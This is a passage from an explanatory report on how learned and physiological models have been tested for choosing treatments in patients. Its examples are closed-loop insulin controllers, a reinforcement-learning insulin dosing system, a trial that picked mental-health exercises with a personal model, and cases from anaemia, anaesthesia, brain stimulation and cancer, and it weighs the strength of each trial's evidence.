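Some of the medical policies described so far have never been used to treat a patient. The heart-pump policies ran only in a simulator, and the mock-ward study of sepsis advice used a mannequin. Insulin controllers have been used much more in patients, but most of them plan with equations written from physiology. In a few small trials, a model learned from patients' own data chose the treatment.

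### Insulin pumps that plan ahead

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make a person confused or unconscious. An artificial pancreas (or closed-loop system) combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm that sets the insulin rate.

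Delays make glucose hard to control. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, explain that rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, while sensor readings lag behind blood glucose. A controller that waits for high glucose acts too late, and it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Many systems therefore use model predictive control (MPC), which can act on a forecast before glucose rises.

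*Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes one such controller, developed at Oregon Health & Science University. Its equations represent how the body regulates glucose, and their state includes quantities that the sensor doesn't measure. A Kalman filter estimates the whole state from the sensor's readings. For example, if the model predicts a glucose level of 9.0 mmol/L and the sensor reads 10.0, the filter might raise the model's value only to 9.4, because the sensor also makes errors, and adjust the unmeasured quantities that could explain the gap. The next plan starts from this corrected state.

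The model is mechanistic, and very little of it is learned from the individual. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* (Haidar, Legault and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Montreal. The controller started with each participant's total daily insulin dose, usual background rate and ratio of insulin to carbohydrate at meals. It then set a new background rate every ten minutes. Participants still entered their meals by hand.

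The trial included 36 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each spent 12 days at home with the automated system and 12 days with a sensor and a pump that they controlled themselves, in random order. The main outcome was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. The table shows median results.

| Measure | Self-controlled pump | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range, whole day | 61% | 69% |
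| Time in range, midnight to 6 am | 60% | 69% |
| Time in range, rest of the day | 64% | 67% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Average glucose (mmol/L) | 9.2 | 8.8 |

The typical participant's time in range rose by about 7 percentage points, or 1.7 hours a day. Most of the gain came at night, when there are no meals to disturb the forecast. The difference in average glucose could have been due to chance. Haidar and colleagues had planned for a gain of 15 points, but they had made the controller less aggressive than earlier versions because nobody was monitoring participants remotely. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. The system controlled insulin automatically 90% of the time and otherwise delivered the person's usual background rate of insulin.

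Larger collections of trials show an effect in the same direction. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) pooled 33 comparisons covering 1,311 patients and found that MPC systems increased time in range by 12.6 percentage points and reduced time in hypoglycaemia by 1.1 points. The size of the gain varied between trials far more than chance would explain. Of the 41 trials in the review, which also covered other algorithms, 18 lasted less than a week and only nine lasted more than a month. The largest followed 168 people for six months.

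Trials have since tested closed-loop treatment in other groups. *Artificial pancreas improves blood glucose in children* (Healthcare Purchasing News) describes a 13-week randomised trial with 102 young children at three American centres. *Study Shows Impressive Time in Range Increase* (diaTribe) reports that people with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, spent 66% of their time in range with a University of Cambridge system, compared with 32% on standard treatment. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a comparison across 28 randomised trials in which every commercial system reduced time in hypoglycaemia. Rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis were similar.

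These trials mostly compare a whole system with manual treatment, so they don't isolate the value of the model. One crossover trial cited by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing MPC with a controller that only reacts to the gap between measured and target glucose. Participants spent 74.4% of their time in range with MPC and 63.7% with the reactive controller, and no more time in hypoglycaemia. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues warn that MPC can do worse when its model doesn't fit a person's sensitivity to insulin, meals or activity. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested an MPC system that adapted every week to each user's data, and concluded that the adaptation needed further refinement.

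### Neural networks that copy a controller

Several recent trials have used neural networks in artificial pancreas systems, but a network that sets the insulin rate hasn't necessarily learned how glucose behaves. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a test in which 15 adults spent 20 hours in a hotel using a "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas" and 20 hours using the university's existing MPC system. BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, describes the network as an implementation of the existing algorithm, which plans with differential equations for human metabolism. The network therefore replaces the planner's calculations, but the knowledge of physiology still comes from the equations.

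The network performed almost identically to the original controller. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report time in range of 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the original, and time in hypoglycaemia of 1.9% and 1.8%. The network needed one-sixth of the computing, which matters because an insulin pump has a small processor. The trial shows that the network copied the controller faithfully in ordinary conditions, but not that a model learned from patients can replace the equations. A network that copies a controller also copies its mistakes.

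Later work made the copy much smaller. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a pilot trial in which six adults spent a week on their usual treatment and a week on AIDANET, a system that can run without users announcing meals. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new network takes up 11 kilobytes instead of 3,500, and that 99% of its small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units. Time in range without meal announcements was 67.7%. With six people and no statistical tests, the pilot could show only that the system was workable. A conference abstract, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, reports that 34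 adults and adolescents had better glucose control with an AI-based fully closed loop system than with their usual systems.

Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues used a network to detect meals that the user hadn't entered and to estimate their size. They trained it on 199 simulated patients and tested it on breakfasts eaten by real patients. It detected 83% of 24 meals, close to its accuracy on simulated patients, and did so about 26 minutes after the person started eating. The system then recommended a dose for the user to confirm. Time above range in the four hours after the meal was 10.8 percentage points lower than with MPC alone, but neither of the trial's two main outcomes improved significantly.

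One of the four false detections in this trial came after a participant ate carbohydrate to prevent or treat low glucose. The network wrongly classified the resulting rise in glucose as a meal, and the response to a meal is more insulin, the opposite of what the person needed. The team plans to switch off detection after a user reports such a snack. One participant's glucose fell below 3.9 mmol/L after a meal dose. Two of the 15 people enrolled left the study, one because of high glucose and one because of high ketones, which the researchers attributed to a ketogenic diet, and the analysis covers only the remaining 13.

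### A glucose model learned from hospital records

RL-DITR is much closer to the methods in the earlier chapters, because its model of the patient is learned. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai. The model divides each day into seven periods, such as before breakfast and after lunch. In this report's terms, it is a learned flow operator, which takes a summary of the patient's history and an insulin dose and returns the summary for the next period, a predicted glucose level and a reward.

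The model's forecasts up to a day ahead had an average error of 2.1 mmol/L on patients from the same source as the training data and 2.3 on an external group. The target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide, so errors this large matter for dosing. The records may also be confounded, because doctors give more insulin to patients whose glucose is hard to control.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside this model to train a dosing policy, and also trained the policy to reproduce the doctors' doses. This second objective works like a conservative penalty. On held-out patients, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of only 1.1 units, so the model's errors at unusual doses had little chance to affect patients. Staying this close to the doctors' doses also limited how much the policy could improve on them.

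Before the trial, the team showed that patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had better glucose control. This is weak evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues obtained the same kind of result for a policy that chose sepsis treatments at random. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each plan preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of cases. This is better evidence, though it reflects the reviewers' opinions and not patient outcomes.

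The trial had 16 patients, who had been admitted to hospital to improve their glucose control. For five days the system recommended insulin doses, and doctors accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%.

There was no control group, so the trial can't separate the system's effect from that of the ward. Patients in a specialist ward, eating hospital meals and with doctors adjusting their insulin, would probably have improved anyway. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but that is too few patients to rule out a common harm. If 17% of such patients had a severe episode within five days, a trial of this size would still have none about one time in twenty.

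A randomised trial reviewed by Rodrigues and colleagues compared a machine-learning system for insulin dosing with senior diabetes specialists over five days in Chinese hospitals. Patients' blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The plausible difference ranged from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8 points better, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the specialists. This is good evidence that a supervised machine-learning system can match experts on a routine task. But doctors adopted 98.9% of its recommendations, so the trial isn't evidence about treatments that experts wouldn't have chosen.

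Controllers that search for doses directly in a learned glucose model are at an earlier stage. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, combine such a model with MPC and a safety layer that keeps every dose within programmed limits. They tested the controller on virtual patients, and caution that average results can look good even when the most vulnerable patients have hypoglycaemia.

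### Eight exercises and a model for each person

*A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* (Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues, September 2026) reports a trial in which a learned dynamical model helped to choose psychological exercises. The trial, AI4U, took place in Germany in 2022 and 2023 and enrolled people aged 14 to 25 with no current mental health condition.

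Participants answered short questionnaires on their phones six to eight times a day for 40 days. The state was their ratings, from 1 to 7, on fifteen of the questions, including mood, stress, worry, loneliness and energy. The actions were eight brief exercises, such as counting breaths or keeping a journal of joyful moments. The first ten days supplied the initial data, and over the next 30 days the app offered exercises right after the questionnaires.

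Each participant had their own recurrent network with 30 units, 15 of which corresponded directly to the questions. The exercises were inputs to the network. The team kept training stable with the technique that Hess and colleagues use. Every night, the system retrained each network from scratch on all the person's data so far, provided the person had completed at least 20 questionnaires and averaged at least 1.5 a day.

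Whenever an exercise was due, the app first made a random choice between two methods, with equal probability. Under one method, it picked any of the eight exercises at random. Under the other, it used the model:

1. It started the network from the person's latest answers.
2. It simulated the next six questionnaires, about a day, once for each exercise.
3. It averaged the predicted ratings over the six questionnaires and 15 questions, after reversing negative items so that higher was always better.
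4. It converted the eight averages into probabilities, giving higher ones to exercises with better predictions, and drew one exercise.

The conversion in the last step, known as a softmax, only weakly favored the exercises with higher predicted ratings. If the model predicted that one exercise would raise the average rating by 0.2 points more than each of the other seven, the chance of choosing it would be 14.9%, compared with 12.5% under random choice. Even a full-point advantage would raise the chance only to 28%. Unless the predicted differences were large, the two methods would have chosen similar exercises, and a trial comparing them could find only a small effect.

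### Why the model stayed near its data

This design removed several common causes of extrapolation. The model could choose only from a fixed menu, and every exercise was presented in the first ten days, so the search could not select an untried dose. The model predicted only one day ahead, starting from fresh answers each time. A search over eight options is also much less prone to the optimizer's curse than a search over thousands of schedules.

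Making half of the decisions at random also kept the data useful. Every exercise had at least a one in sixteen chance of selection at each decision point, so overlap held by design. Selection depended only on recorded answers and chance, which rules out the hidden confounding that made a helpful drug look harmful in the hospital example. A model retrained on these data could keep comparing exercises fairly, whereas a system that always gave the exercise it rated highest would gradually stop learning about the others.

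The states had no such protection. Rauschenberg and colleagues caution against assuming that the model can recognise a crisis or decline absent from a person's data. They consider the approach suitable for maintaining wellbeing in familiar conditions, but not for detecting or treating a crisis. There was also little data, with only about 80 questionnaires from the first ten days to inform a model of 15 variables and eight exercises.

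### What the trial found

Of the 58 people who started, nine gave too little data for a model, and the other 49 entered the randomised phase. The main analysis covers 42 of them, because a server restart damaged the records of six and one had too few answers. The team had planned for 60.

The researchers compared ratings at the next questionnaire, typically about two and a half hours later.

| Outcome | Difference, model-based minus random choice | p-value |
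|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.147 | 0.044 |
| Positive affect (feeling good, relaxed, satisfied) | 0.012 | 0.839 |
| Negative affect (feeling scared, down, sad) | 0.093 | 0.103 |

The gain in resilience, measured with a single question about being able to handle any difficulties that arise, was about a seventh of a point on a seven-point scale. If there were no real effect on any of three independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be about 14%, so the result is weak evidence of a benefit. Rauschenberg and colleagues call it an initial signal that needs a larger trial.

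Even if the benefit is real, the trial doesn't show that the model's predictions were accurate. The model may have favoured exercises that work better for most people, in which case a simple ranking of the eight exercises would do as well as a personal network. A comparison group that received the exercises with the best average results could have tested this. The model also maximised the average of 15 ratings over a day, whereas the researchers measured three outcomes a few hours later.

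The team recorded no serious adverse events, but a 40-day study of 49 healthy volunteers could reveal only frequent ones. General resilience rose during the study, but every participant received both methods of choosing, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The rise could have come from the exercises, the season or the habit of answering questions about their feelings.

### Did the model know which exercise would help?

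A companion study, *Computational network models for forecasting and control of mental health trajectories* (Fechtelpeter, Rauschenberg and colleagues, 2025), used data from 145 people in three trials from the same project to test the forecasts. The researchers chose the models' settings on the first group and tested the models on the other two, each time training on a person's past data and forecasting the rest of the next day.

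The recurrent networks had an average error of 0.83 points in one test group and 0.80 in the other. They did better than the linear models that psychologists often use, although in one group the advantage over one of these models wasn't significant. Repeating the person's last answers gave errors of 0.87 and 0.86, not significantly worse than the networks in either group. Feelings change slowly over a few hours, so this forecast is hard to beat. But it can't help choose an exercise, because it is the same whichever one the person does.

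For that purpose, the better test is whether the model can rank the exercises. For each person, Fechtelpeter and colleagues ranked the eight exercises by predicted effect and by the average change in answers that followed them, then correlated the two rankings. The mean correlation was 0.25 in one group and 0.33 in the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, and both means were significantly above zero. When the team shuffled the times of the exercises, the correlations fell to about zero, so the models had picked up something specific to the exercises.

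The correlation varied widely between people. It was above 0.5 for about 31% of them and 0.1 or less, sometimes negative, for about a third. For that third, the predicted ranking was no better than a guess or was misleading. Some of this variation must be noise, because the observed effect of an exercise on one person is based on a limited number of occasions, and everything else in their day also affects their answers. The data can't yet show whether the model works only for some people or works weakly for everyone.

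Fechtelpeter and colleagues also used the networks to look for the best feeling to target with an intervention. They simulated a push on each feeling, and pushes on feeling relaxed or satisfied spread furthest to the others. None of the eight exercises acts on a single feeling, so these pushes are new actions, and the result is a hypothesis for future exercises. The exercise rankings, by contrast, have at least some support from what happened to participants.

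### Anaemia, anaesthesia, brain stimulation and cancer

Dialysis patients often need a drug that stimulates red blood cell production, and their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, tends to swing above and below the target. *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability* reports a randomised pilot trial in which MPC, using a mechanistic model of red blood cell production, recommended the doses. Patients reached the target more often than under standard care, and their haemoglobin varied less. They also tended to use less of the drug, though the reduction was statistically significant only after adjustment for body weight. As with insulin, the dynamics came from physiological equations fitted to the patient's data.

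The propofol pumps mentioned earlier already use mechanistic models in the operating theatre. The anaesthetist chooses a target concentration, and the model sets the infusion rate to reach it. The pump does not measure the drug in the blood, so the anaesthetist corrects its errors by watching the patient and changing the target. The learned corrections of Meir and colleagues have no comparable record of use in patients.

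Some implanted brain stimulators also respond to the patient's brain activity. One device for epilepsy delivers pulses when it detects patterns associated with seizures, and adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease raise or lower the current when a brain rhythm crosses a threshold. Clinicians set the detection rules and the range of stimulation for these devices, which don't use a learned model of the brain's dynamics to search for the best pulse. Their success therefore doesn't validate plans like those computed from brain scans of people who had recovered from depression, in work that involved no stimulation.

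The best-known example in cancer used a model to design one treatment rule for all patients instead of a plan for each. Researchers at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida started from mechanistic equations for competition between drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, which suggested that leaving some sensitive cells alive would hold back the resistant ones. In a small trial in men with advanced prostate cancer, doctors paused the drug abiraterone when a blood marker of the tumour had fallen by half, and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. The men went longer before their cancer progressed than similar patients on continuous treatment, and used about half as much of the drug. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two approaches, so differences between the groups could explain part of the benefit.
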